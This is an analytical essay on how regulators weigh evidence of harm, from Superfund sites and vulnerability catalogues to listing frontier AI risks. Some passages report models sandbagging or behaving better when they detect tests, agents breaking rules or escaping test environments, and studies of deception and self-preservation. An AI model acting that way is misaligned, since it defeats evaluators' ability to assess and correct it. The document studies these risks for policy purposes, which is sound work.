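Hazardous waste was the EPA's clearest case of high effort and modest risk. For each site in the Superfund programme, which cleans up abandoned waste dumps, EPA officials choose a target for the cancer risk that may remain after cleanup. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), the economists Viscusi and Hamilton used data on 130 sites to find out what determined those targets.

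Political variables and biases in judging risk explained much of the pattern. The biases included the availability heuristic, which is judging a danger more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, and anchoring, which is staying too close to a starting figure. The officials also treated risks to people who might one day live near a site the same as risks to people already living there. Political factors had the most effect on the least efficient clean-ups, where the EPA paid the most for each cancer it prevented.

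Hamilton and Viscusi's companion study of 150 Superfund sites, *How costly is “clean”?* (1999), found that most clean-ups would prevent less than a tenth of one cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case prevented. They and their assistants drew the data from thousands of pages of EPA documents on sites where the agency had chosen a remedy in 1991 or 1992, according to *The Superfund Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology.

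Other economists judged the EPA more favorably. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied more than 100 sites and found that the EPA preferred permanent solutions but took their cost into account. At larger sites, it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million extra to burn contaminated soil instead of sealing it in place. They found little evidence that the wealth or make-up of the surrounding community affected this trade-off. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund*, which summarizes research on 110 sites, reports that the agency balanced benefits against costs as far as the law allowed.

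These findings are compatible, because an agency can dislike spending money and still aim for a stricter target where voters are well organised. Hamilton and Viscusi's work is stronger on whether the clean-ups were worth their cost, because they estimated how many people each site would harm. However, they counted only cancers, and they based their measure of harm on the EPA's risk assessments, so any error in those assessments would carry over into their results. Both teams also looked only at sites already in the programme, so they could not tell whether the EPA had overlooked worse ones.

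### Scoring drugs

British law puts illegal drugs into Class A, B or C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) compared those classes with scores from a panel of specialists, who met for one day to assess 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown. The panel weighted the criteria and added up each drug's weighted scores to give a total out of 100, much as WHO did for its priority diseases.

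Global Family Doctor's *Alcohol the most harmful drug* reports that alcohol scored highest for harm at 72, ahead of heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Ecstasy scored 9 and LSD 7, yet both are in Class A alongside heroin. Across the drugs, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between harm score and legal class.

In *Societal and Individual Harms from Specific Substances of Abuse*, Kraemer calls the method "sophisticated", but it rests on the consensus of a small group. The panel's members were not neutral either. The government had dismissed Nutt as chair of its drug advisory council the year before, after he publicly disputed its classifications, and he then founded the committee that did the scoring. Nothing suggests the panel rigged the result, but a different group might have given different weights to crime or family life.

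A larger problem is that the scores describe present harm, which depends partly on a drug's legal status. Harm to others made up 46 of alcohol's 72 points, and much of that comes from the number of people who drink. A banned drug may score low because the ban keeps most people away from it. The economist Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues objected in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011) that a government can't classify drugs from such a ranking alone. It would need to know how much harm each drug would do under each kind of control. The Nutt scores do show that British classes don't track present harm, though Nutt and colleagues noted that harm was never the only consideration behind the classes.

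### Which software flaws do attackers use?

Software provides the best test, because the harm is frequent and security companies record it. Tens of thousands of new flaws are found every year, more than any organisation can fix at once. For years many relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. The security standard for companies that handle payment cards, for example, required them to fix every flaw scoring 4 or more, according to *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018). The score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw and how easily. This makes it much closer to a measure of hazard than of risk, though people often used it to measure risk.

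In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci asked whether the score predicted real attacks. A preliminary version, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), gives the detailed counts. The US national database held 49,599 flaws, and the security company Symantec had seen attackers use 1,277.

| Severity score | Flaws in the national database | Flaws used in attacks | Share used in attacks |
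|---|---|---|---|
| High (9 or more) | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium (6 to 9) | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Low (under 6) | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

The score had some predictive value, since attackers were about seven times as likely to use a high-scoring flaw (9 or above) as a low-scoring one. But more than nine in ten high-scoring flaws never appeared in an attack. Of the flaws that attackers did use, more than half scored below 9, and one in five had a low score. An organisation that fixed only the high-scoring flaws would have done a lot of unnecessary work and left most of the flaws that attackers used unfixed.

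Allodi and Massacci then compared flaws that attackers had used with samples of similar flaws, a method doctors had used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. Fixing flaws based on a high score alone reduced the risk by only about 3 percent. Fixing high-scoring flaws for which attack code had been published, or was for sale on the black market, reduced it by as much as 60 percent.

The comparison may slightly understate the score's usefulness, because some of the characteristics used for matching also feed into the score. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* found that attackers used high-impact flaws far more often than low-impact ones, which suggests that parts of the score are more informative than the total. Symantec's records also have gaps. The company can miss attacks on rare software or on a single victim, and its data show whether attackers had used a flaw but not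 how often.

### A catalogue of proven attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), by contrast, adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only if the flaw has an official identifier, there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack, and there is a clear remedy. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that a researcher's demonstration doesn't count as an attack, but a failed attempt does, even one on a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attackers.

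This rule keeps false alarms rare, but somebody has to be attacked before a flaw can go on the list. It can also leave out flaws that attackers are already using if nobody knows how to fix them, which makes sense for a list of repairs but would be a mistake in a list of dangers. Outsiders can't always check the evidence. SecurityWeek noted that some entries had no public reports of attacks, although CISA had confirmed that attackers had used every flaw on the list.

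The catalogue is also incomplete. It held about 1,500 entries at the end of 2025, whereas *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 different flaws every month. The gap is too large to ignore, although some of it probably comes from looser definitions of an attack.

Jacobs works on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the international association of security teams that publishes the scores, has compared two rules for choosing which of about 139,000 flaws to fix. A team that fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have fixed 57 percent of them. This would have covered 82 percent of the flaws that attackers went on to use, but only 4 percent of the team's repairs would have been to such flaws.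 A team that fixed every flaw with an EPSS estimate of at least 10 percent would have fixed under 3 percent of them and covered 63 percent of the flaws that attackers used. About two-thirds of its repairs would have been to flaws that attackers used.

Prediction saves work, but it missed 37 percent of the flaws that attackers used, twice as many as the severity rule did. An organisation that could manage the extra repairs, and for which one break-in would be disastrous, might still prefer the severity rule. Empirical Security, whose staff helped create the prediction system, reports a 23 percent improvement in the June 2026 version in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The method depends on sensors that detect attacks somebody has already described, so it works best for the kinds of software and attack that defenders already watch.

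US policy has moved in the same direction. In June 2026 CISA replaced two older directives and stopped requiring federal agencies to prioritise by severity score. Agencies must now consider whether a system is open to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to make repairs in the worst combinations, and must also check whether an intruder has already got in, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026). The security company Tenable points out that one of the older directives had set flat deadlines for every flaw in the catalogue.

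CISA (2026) said that AI may shorten the time between the release of a software patch and the first attack, which also matters for lists of AI risks. If that time shrinks, a list that requires proof of an attack becomes less useful, and defenders have to rely more on prediction.

### Why attention drifts away from harm

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarised the best-known research on how people judge dangers. He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while fifteen experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths fairly closely, but the public's depended more on dread, which people feel most strongly about dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly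 distributed. Slovic also found a separate dimension, unfamiliarity, which is high for dangers that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects.

Several AI risks would rank high on both dread and unfamiliarity. A model that escapes control is frightening and unfamiliar, whereas software that unfairly rejects job applicants is neither. Loss of control would therefore probably attract more attention than discrimination, even if the evidence for both were equally good. That extra attention can still be rational, because people dread risks partly for their potential for catastrophe, which is also part of their severity.

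Dread explains why some dangers catch on, and *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, describes how fear of them spreads. Someone voices a fear, and others who know little about the subject take it as evidence of a real danger. The more people repeat the fear, the more plausible it sounds to the next person. Those who doubt it may keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein call people who start or feed such a cascade on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

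One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical dump. Alarm about it became a national story in 1978, and Congress created Superfund two years later. They argue that the evidence of harm to residents was weak. If they are right, a cascade started the mismatch that the EPA's staff noticed in 1987, and the Superfund statute kept it going after most people had stopped thinking about Love Canal. But well-founded warnings can also spread from person to person, so how fast concern grows does not show whether it is justified.

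Research funding can have a similar effect even if officials look only at the evidence. Suppose two hazards are equally dangerous, and any one study has a 30 percent chance of detecting the harm. The hazard that funders care about gets six studies, and the other gets one. The first hazard then has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of at least one positive study, while the second has a 30 percent chance. A body that lists any hazard with a positive study will probably list the first and miss the second.

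More studies also mean more chances of a false finding of harm. If a suspected hazard is harmless and each study has a 5 percent chance of finding harm by chance, six studies give a 26 percent chance of at least one false finding. A body can reduce this risk by weighing all the studies together, including negative ones, but that doesn't make up for studies that haven't been done.

Inside the EPA, Morgenstern saw that established programmes collected data on pollutants and ways to control them, and could use the data to justify larger budgets. A programme for a new problem had little data, so it had trouble making its case. AI companies have published tests for cyber offence and biological weapons for several years, which gives these risks a similar advantage over risks that few people have tried to measure.

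### How common are false alarms?

If attention often pushes harmless things onto lists, regulators' records should contain many false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for them in a chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a report by the European Environment Agency. Hansen, Tickner and a colleague had earlier collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, from published work and from interviews with specialists in regulation. They accepted only four:

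- **Swine flu in 1976.** The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** American officials required warnings on the sweetener because of tumours in rats that later research found irrelevant to people.
- **Food irradiation.** Authorities restricted the treatment of food with radiation over fears for consumers' health that later studies did not bear out.
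- **Southern corn leaf blight.** Farmers and officials prepared for a repeat of the severe American crop disease of 1970, which did not return on that scale.

Hansen and his colleagues sorted the other 84 cases into several groups. In some, the risk turned out to be real, and in others the science was still unsettled. Some were not mistaken regulation because regulators had never acted. The rest included cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or where the dispute was really about trading one risk for another.

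Four out of 88, or about 5 percent, is a share of alleged false alarms. Because the 88 weren't sampled from everything regulators have listed, the figure doesn't measure how often regulations prove unnecessary, and it can't show how many harmless items sit on lists without anyone complaining. It does weaken the argument of critics who rely on famous examples, since one would expect them to choose their best cases.

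The definition of a false alarm was also demanding. Scientists can seldom prove that a substance does no harm at all, so doubtful cases stay in Hansen and Tickner's "unsettled" group indefinitely. Sceptics of regulation get a very different count because they require proof of harm instead. In *But Is It True?* (1995), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined a series of well-known environmental scares and judged most of them false, unproven or greatly exaggerated.

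The chapter also leaves out a kind of error that the Superfund studies found repeatedly, in which a regulator addresses real hazards but gets its priorities badly wrong. Most of the waste sites did contain something harmful, so they were not false alarms. The mistake, if it was one, was spending $100 million or more to prevent one cancer when the same money could have prevented many more elsewhere.

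### What attention can tell a regulator

The comparisons show that officials' effort has often not matched the best available estimates of harm, and that the mismatch has usually favoured dangers that people notice. They suggest, but do not prove, that public attention caused the mismatch. Researchers could not randomly vary how much the public worried about each waste site or animal, and the law, the cost of acting and the effects of earlier protection explain part of the mismatch.

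Attention can also be evidence of harm, depending on whose it is. Allodi and Massacci found that about 76 percent of the software flaws for which criminals were selling attack tools appeared in Symantec's records of real attacks. The figure was 4 percent for flaws with published demonstration code but no tool on sale, and 2 percent for flaws with neither. Researchers often publish demonstration code to earn a reward or a reputation, whereas criminals pay for a tool because they expect to use it.

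For AI, evidence that criminals are paying for a way around a model's safeguards should therefore count for more than many articles about the same danger. Mentions in research papers and recognition in international frameworks are probably closer to the demonstration code. But criminals' interest doesn't help identify dangers that nobody intends, such as an agent that breaks rules to finish a job. For those, regulators should listen to people who would see the harm early, such as the engineers who run the agents.

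Attention may also reflect what people value. Someone who would rather save the bald eagle than an obscure minnow isn't mistaken about extinction, and residents who want a dump removed rather than just sealed may know the cancer risk is small. For this reason, Slovic thought the public's wider idea of risk contained some wisdom. A danger that people can't refuse, or that falls on those who gain nothing from it, may deserve stricter treatment than an equally deadly one that people choose.

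A regulator can consider whether a risk is voluntary, familiar or fair without letting that change its estimate of how likely or how large the harm is. In 1987, the EPA's staff left these qualities out of their rankings, and politicians who cared about them could take them into account afterwards and still see the original estimate of harm.

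## How much evidence should a frontier AI risk need?

When the EPA's staff ranked environmental problems in 1987, they could draw on decades of research into how pollutants harm people. Regulators of frontier AI have to estimate harm from model tests, trials with volunteers, accidents, crime reports, records of how people use a model, written scenarios and forecasts. None of these sources measures risk directly, so a regulator has to know what each can show before deciding how much evidence to require for listing a risk.

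### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability tests, which score a model on a set task, measure hazard rather than risk. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code containing a planted flaw, which makes the test cheap to run and much easier than a real attack. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin with the cheap test and require a harder one only if the model does well or other signs point to danger, since a model that fails the easy test is unlikely to manage a real attack. Mougan and several co-authors work at the AI Office,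 though they wrote in a personal capacity.

That reasoning assumes that the model is trying. China's framework cites industry reports of models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and a model that deliberately failed the easier test would avoid the harder ones. Tests of behaviour have the opposite problem, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Suppose a regulator sees a 50 percent chance that a model would break rules to finish a job, and a test catches such a model 80 percent of the time. A clean result lowers that chance to about 17 percent. If the model recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, the catch rate falls to 40 percent, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 38 percent. Misbehaviour in a test still counts as evidence, although researchers sometimes provoke it with artificial instructions.

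The quality of tests also varies by risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes tests for cyber offence as quite mature and tests for harmful manipulation as at an early stage. It warns that many safety tests use questions written by other models, which can be unreliable. Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they test. Martino Lena points out that they decide when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result, and need not disclose that they made these choices. As a partial remedy, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before the test where possible.

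A controlled study of novices comes closer to measuring risk. Researchers give some volunteers a model and others only a search engine, then measure how much the model helps with a task such as a harmless stand-in for a step in making a pathogen. But these studies are expensive, so they tend to be small. If 2 of 20 people succeed with a search engine and 5 of 20 with a model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time. Volunteers may also be less determined than terrorists, and the company may have released a better model by the time the results appear. Even careful studies can be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and report formats. It adds that they pay less attention to special arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted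 users more access, than to the ordinary public release.

Incidents show that something can happen outside a laboratory, and near misses show which safeguards almost failed. Neither gives a rate without a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Reporting rules may also miss important cases. The AI Act's rules covered the Hugging Face break-in, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that they may not cover future incidents.

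AI companies also publish reports about criminals and propagandists they have caught using their models. These reports show intent as well as capability, just as a market for attack tools shows that people intend to exploit software flaws and are able to. But a company can catch only its own users, not people who run an open model on their own computers. A rise in reported cases may also mean either more misuse or just better detection.

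Usage records collected after release can show how many people a hazard reaches. The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently, according to the European Commission. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies could use these records to monitor models and assess systemic risks. The records could reveal, for instance, that far more people discuss suicide with a chatbot than its developer expected. They can't show what those people did afterwards, or what they would have done without the chatbot.

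A threat scenario sets out the steps between a model and a harm, so testers know what to look for. It can also mislead, because a detailed story seems more likely than it is. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the whole scenario has only a 26 percent chance. But attackers can try again or take another route, so multiplying the probabilities of one scenario's steps can understate the danger.

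Forecasts can cover harms that haven't happened yet. For the tier forecasts that the Code requires, companies may draw on aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. Pooling forecasts cancels out some individual errors but not a mistake that every forecaster shares. Within a year or two, regulators can check a forecast of when a model will pass a particular cyber test, but they can't check a forecast of a catastrophe in time for the result to be useful.

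Another weakness of expert surveys is that readers easily mistake which question the experts answered. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. Those figures show how well experts expect a measure to work if competent regulators enforce it, not how likely the risks are. Also, only about 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry.

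### The argument over waiting for evidence

In September 2024, California was deciding whether to adopt SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one it passed a year later. At that time, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. Otherwise, they wrote, a law may do more harm than good. They wanted research on a wide range of dangers, from discrimination and scams to biological weapons, that would measure what AI adds to existing technology.

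They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain capability, with responses agreed in advance. People who disagree about how likely something is can still agree on what to do if it happens. Transformer, an online publication about AI, noted that the blueprint closely resembles the "if-then commitments" in companies' safety plans, which require a company to have certain safeguards once a model can do certain things.

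Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence favours some risks over others, because the existing evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. They gave several reasons:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
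- **Some harms are harder to measure.** Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice remains in how it describes them.
- **New kinds of disaster have no record.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it.
- **Researchers study what they know.** Work on fairness often reflects Western concerns about race and gender and can miss discrimination by caste in India.

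Companies produce more evidence about some risks than others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers' safety frameworks focus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. A regulator who listed only the risks with the most test results would largely be copying the companies' choices.

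Casper and his co-authors also compared calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They complained that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. According to a note added in October 2024, several did have unlisted affiliations. Readers were entitled to know about those ties, but the ties don't show that the researchers' argument is wrong.

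The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments learn from registering models, reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

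The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured more transparency, reports of harm after release and possibly a register of capable models. The main disagreement is about timing. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study of which companies to cover and how much to make them disclose, while Casper and his co-authors wanted governments to impose the duties first and learn from the results. Casper's reply is more convincing on this point, because the companies hold most of the information that such a study would need.

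It helps less with a list. A list exists to choose between dangers, and the 15 measures don't require that choice because they all apply whatever the risk. An entry on the Code's list also combines a process rule, the duty to test, with a substantive one, the duty to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. The case for acting on thin evidence is therefore stronger for common tests of unlisted risks than for a full entry.

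Later work has sought a middle position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study commissioned by the state's governor, counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. Mougan and colleagues observe that work on evidence-based policy leaves open how much testing a regulator can legally justify. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, so a regulator may not demand an expensive test if a cheaper one would be equally informative. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes safety evidence before release among ten gaps in the country's rules.

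*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to grade the evidence for a frontier AI risk. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could make a model hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. A study rated "insufficient" on any one of these counted as speculative.

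The review's overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the harm. No study rated highly on whether its findings would hold in real use. The two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other computers had opposing results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, but this verdict changed with how strictly the team scored the studies. The verdict is also a poor reason to trust a clean test result today, because the review covered only models released up to mid-2025.

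The review's main lesson for regulators is that a single standard of evidence would favor risks that can be tested safely. For example, researchers can't responsibly let a model try to spread across the real internet, so the best evidence on that danger may never exist. The review therefore recommends adjusting the standard to the type of risk. This is reasonable, but it could excuse weak evidence for almost any risk unless the regulator specifies the adjustment before looking at the results.

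### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It is sensible to consider this before listing a danger. For example, if a library would help a poisoner as much as a chatbot does, a duty on AI companies would prevent few poisonings.

The answer depends on what a model is compared with, and companies choose different comparisons. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some compare a model with human experts, some with an earlier state of the world, some with their own previous model and some with their competitors' models. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds €300 million a year to the damage from some crime. If each company compares its model with the latest rival, none has to report more than €300 million, even though the ten models together add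 €3 billion a year compared with a world without such models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that comparing risk with competitors in this way could weaken standards across the industry. It scored every company below 25 percent on how clearly it defined the risk it would tolerate, so companies have few fixed limits to prevent this.

A regulator can avoid the problem by using one fixed baseline for the list, such as the tools people had before frontier models. California's law does something similar when it ignores information available only from other AI models. Comparing a model with its rivals makes more sense for decisions about a single release. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, holding back another may prevent little harm.

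Some companies' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk clauses", which let them respond to a competitor's unsafe release. The Taskforce discussed these clauses at its July meeting, but CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, published two accounts that differ on what the response might be. In one, a company might advance its own models' capabilities, while in the other, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, it might change its approach to safety. According to both, the AI Office wanted companies to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, but neither defines "exceptional". Unless the AI Office defines the term narrowly, the least careful company could set the level of risk that the others accept.

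### Putting a number on "enough"

Suppose that assessing a risk costs companies €20 million a year in total. If the risk is real, it causes an expected loss of €10 billion a year, and listing it would cut that loss by a tenth, or €1 billion. Companies pay for the assessments whether or not the risk is real, so with *p* as the chance that it is real, listing pays on average when

*p* × €1 billion > €20 million

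This is true once *p* exceeds 2 percent. The general formula is *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm (€20 million here) and *M* is the harm prevented minus the cost of the assessment (€980 million here).

The threshold changes in proportion to the size of the loss. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence must be to reach the threshold if the regulator starts by assuming a 1 percent chance that the risk is real. Strength is measured by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the risk were real than if it were not.

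| Expected annual loss if the risk is real | Annual saving from listing | Listing pays above | Evidence needed from a 1 percent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | €10 billion | 0.2% | None, because 1 percent is already enough |
| €10 billion | €1 billion | 2% | About 2 times likelier |
| €1 billion | €100 million | 20% | About 25 times likelier |

One suggestive experiment might justify treating a risk as twice as likely as before. Justifying a 25-fold increase would probably take several good studies that don't share the same flaws. A regulator who demanded the same evidence in all three cases would either list too many small risks or miss large ones.

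The calculation counts only the cost of testing, but listing a risk could also delay useful models. If those delays cost €180 million a year, the total would be €200 million and the threshold for the €10 billion risk would rise from 2 percent to 20 percent. This possibility is why some people demand strong evidence for policies that require a large commitment. Skilled testers are also scarce, so a new entry may take them away from a risk that deserves them more. Finally, an average treats one irreversible catastrophe like a series of smaller losses that people can recover from, though most people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe.

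The assumed saving of a tenth may be the least reliable number in the formula. If nobody has a test that works, listing the risk might save nothing, and then no probability, however high, would justify the cost of the assessments. But listing it can lead people to develop better tests, a benefit the formula also ignores.

Cheaper assessment lowers the threshold. Suppose companies first use a screening test, costing €1 million in total, that clears four-fifths of the models. Assessing the rest costs €4 million, so the total falls from €20 million to €5 million and the threshold from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If the test wrongly clears models that account for a quarter of the danger, the saving falls to €750 million and the threshold rises to about 0.7 percent. Even a flawed screening test can be worth using, but less so if models learn to underperform on it on purpose.

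When the imagined loss is very large, the probability needed to justify listing a risk becomes too low to be useful. For a loss of €10 trillion a year, listing would be worth the cost at any probability above 0.002 percent, and nobody can tell a 0.002 percent chance from zero. Almost any catastrophe that somebody can describe would qualify. A regulator therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however severe the estimated loss.

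### Three risks on the evidence of 2026

IARC grades human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately before combining them. A similar rule for AI could separately grade real-world harm (incidents, misuse reports and records of use), controlled studies (capability tests and trials with volunteers), and mechanism (the evidence for each step from a model to a harm). Forecasts and surveys would not count toward the grades, because they are opinions about the other evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives a good reason to keep the grades separate, which is that averaging can let strong evidence on one point hide a serious weakness on another.

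The table roughly applies IARC's grades and combinations to three risks that the Code treats differently. Cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, automated AI research is a possible source of another, and chatbots' effect on mental health is only an example for companies to consider.

| Risk | Harm in the world | Controlled studies | Mechanism | Equivalent IARC group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
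| Cyber offence | Sufficient | Sufficient | Strong | 1, established |
| Harm to users' mental health | Limited | Limited | Limited | 2B, possible |
| Automated AI research | Inadequate | Limited | Limited | 3, not classifiable |

Cyber offence easily meets the standard of evidence. The evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that the British committee lists, in which agents escaped from test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. These cases establish the hazard without any need to ask whether a human intruder would have succeeded without the model. They are less useful for estimating its size, because when a criminal uses a model, investigators may not be able to tell how much damage the same person would have done with older tools.

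The other two grades are also high. Cyber offence has some of the best capability tests, and security experts understand the steps of an attack well enough to test each one. Even without the incidents, this evidence would have put cyber offence in the "probable" group, as happened with the flame retardant TCPP, which reached that group without useful human studies. A regulator using a rule like IARC's can therefore list a risk before it has harmed anyone.

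Evidence about mental health is harder to interpret. Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young people who had confided in chatbots. Investigators can read in the logs exactly what a model wrote to a person in crisis, which is more than they know about most suspected causes of suicide. But people who are already lonely or ill may use chatbots more often. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. About 10,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot raised that number by 5 percent, it would cause 500 more deaths a year, and investigators could not detect the increase from individual cases.

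Controlled studies can fill part of the gap. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot for a few weeks and then measure loneliness or dependence, though such trials are too small and short to measure suicide or psychosis. They can also test how models respond to simulated users in distress. With limited evidence in each stream, the risk would be in the "possible" group. It would move to "probable" if good trials found harm or if studies established the mechanism. It would qualify for a watch tier without a precautionary rule.

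More evidence of harm might not get this risk onto the Code's mandatory list. It could fail the specificity test, as discrimination did, because older chatbots can also encourage a delusion or keep a lonely person talking. The most useful study for the EU would compare how older and newer models affect similar users. If newer models did more harm because they were more convincing or remembered more about the user, the case for listing the risk would be much stronger.

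Automated AI research has the weakest evidence of the three, even though the capability is easy to observe. Models already write much of the code at the companies that build them. The feared harm would come later, if faster research produced a dangerous model before anyone had safeguards for it. If a company's models improve faster than expected, outsiders can't easily tell whether AI researchers, more computer chips or better human ideas were responsible. Tests on research tasks have a similar limit, because a model may speed up programming while the company still waits weeks for experiments to finish.

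The final step, from a more capable model to a loss of control, depends on evidence that Uuk and colleagues graded as weakly plausible. The incidents of summer 2026 came after the models in their review and would probably strengthen that grade. But they assessed the danger of an agent that seeks power and resists correction, which is different from an agent that breaks rules to finish a job.

Automated research would therefore need a precautionary rule. The precautionary principle already binds EU authorities, as Mougan and colleagues point out, so the AI Office would not need a new legal basis for taking precautions. To keep out purely imaginary disasters, the rule could set three conditions, all of which automated research meets: a written account of how the harm would happen, observations or tests that support at least the first step, and a potential loss large enough to justify acting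 on a small probability.

A temporary duty to run common tests would then be enough, provided that each company also reported how much of its research is done by AI models. The AI Office already follows the subject. According to Uuk's newsletter, it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November 2026. With comparable figures from every company, the office could see whether research speeds up as models do more of it, though it would also need figures on chips and staff to rule out other explanations.

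## Who should decide, and how should interested parties take part?

IARC uses a panel of scientists, the Stockholm Convention uses a meeting of governments, and the EU's Code uses a group of drafters working alongside companies. These three groups could read the same evidence on automated AI research and make three different decisions.

| | IARC | Stockholm Convention | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
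| Who weighs the evidence | A working group of scientists | A committee of government-appointed experts | Outside experts chosen by the AI Office |
| Who settles the list | The same scientists | The member governments | The same experts, working with companies and others |
| Main protection | Against pressure from people who would bear the cost | Against bans that governments will not enforce | Against duties that nobody can carry out |
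| Main weakness | Nobody at the meeting answers for the consequences | Delay and bargaining | Companies can threaten not to sign |

IARC's scientists can ignore the cost of their classifications because these don't directly impose duties on anyone. A manufacturer therefore gains little by telling them about lost jobs. Voters can't replace the scientists, but a government that disagrees with them can decline to act.

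Under the Stockholm Convention, governments can openly consider jobs and substitutes, and they are more likely to enforce a ban they agreed to themselves. But they also appoint the experts on the convention's review committee, so a country that makes a chemical can dispute the science when it is really worried about the cost. The committee argued for nine years over short-chain chlorinated paraffins, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that argument was about science.

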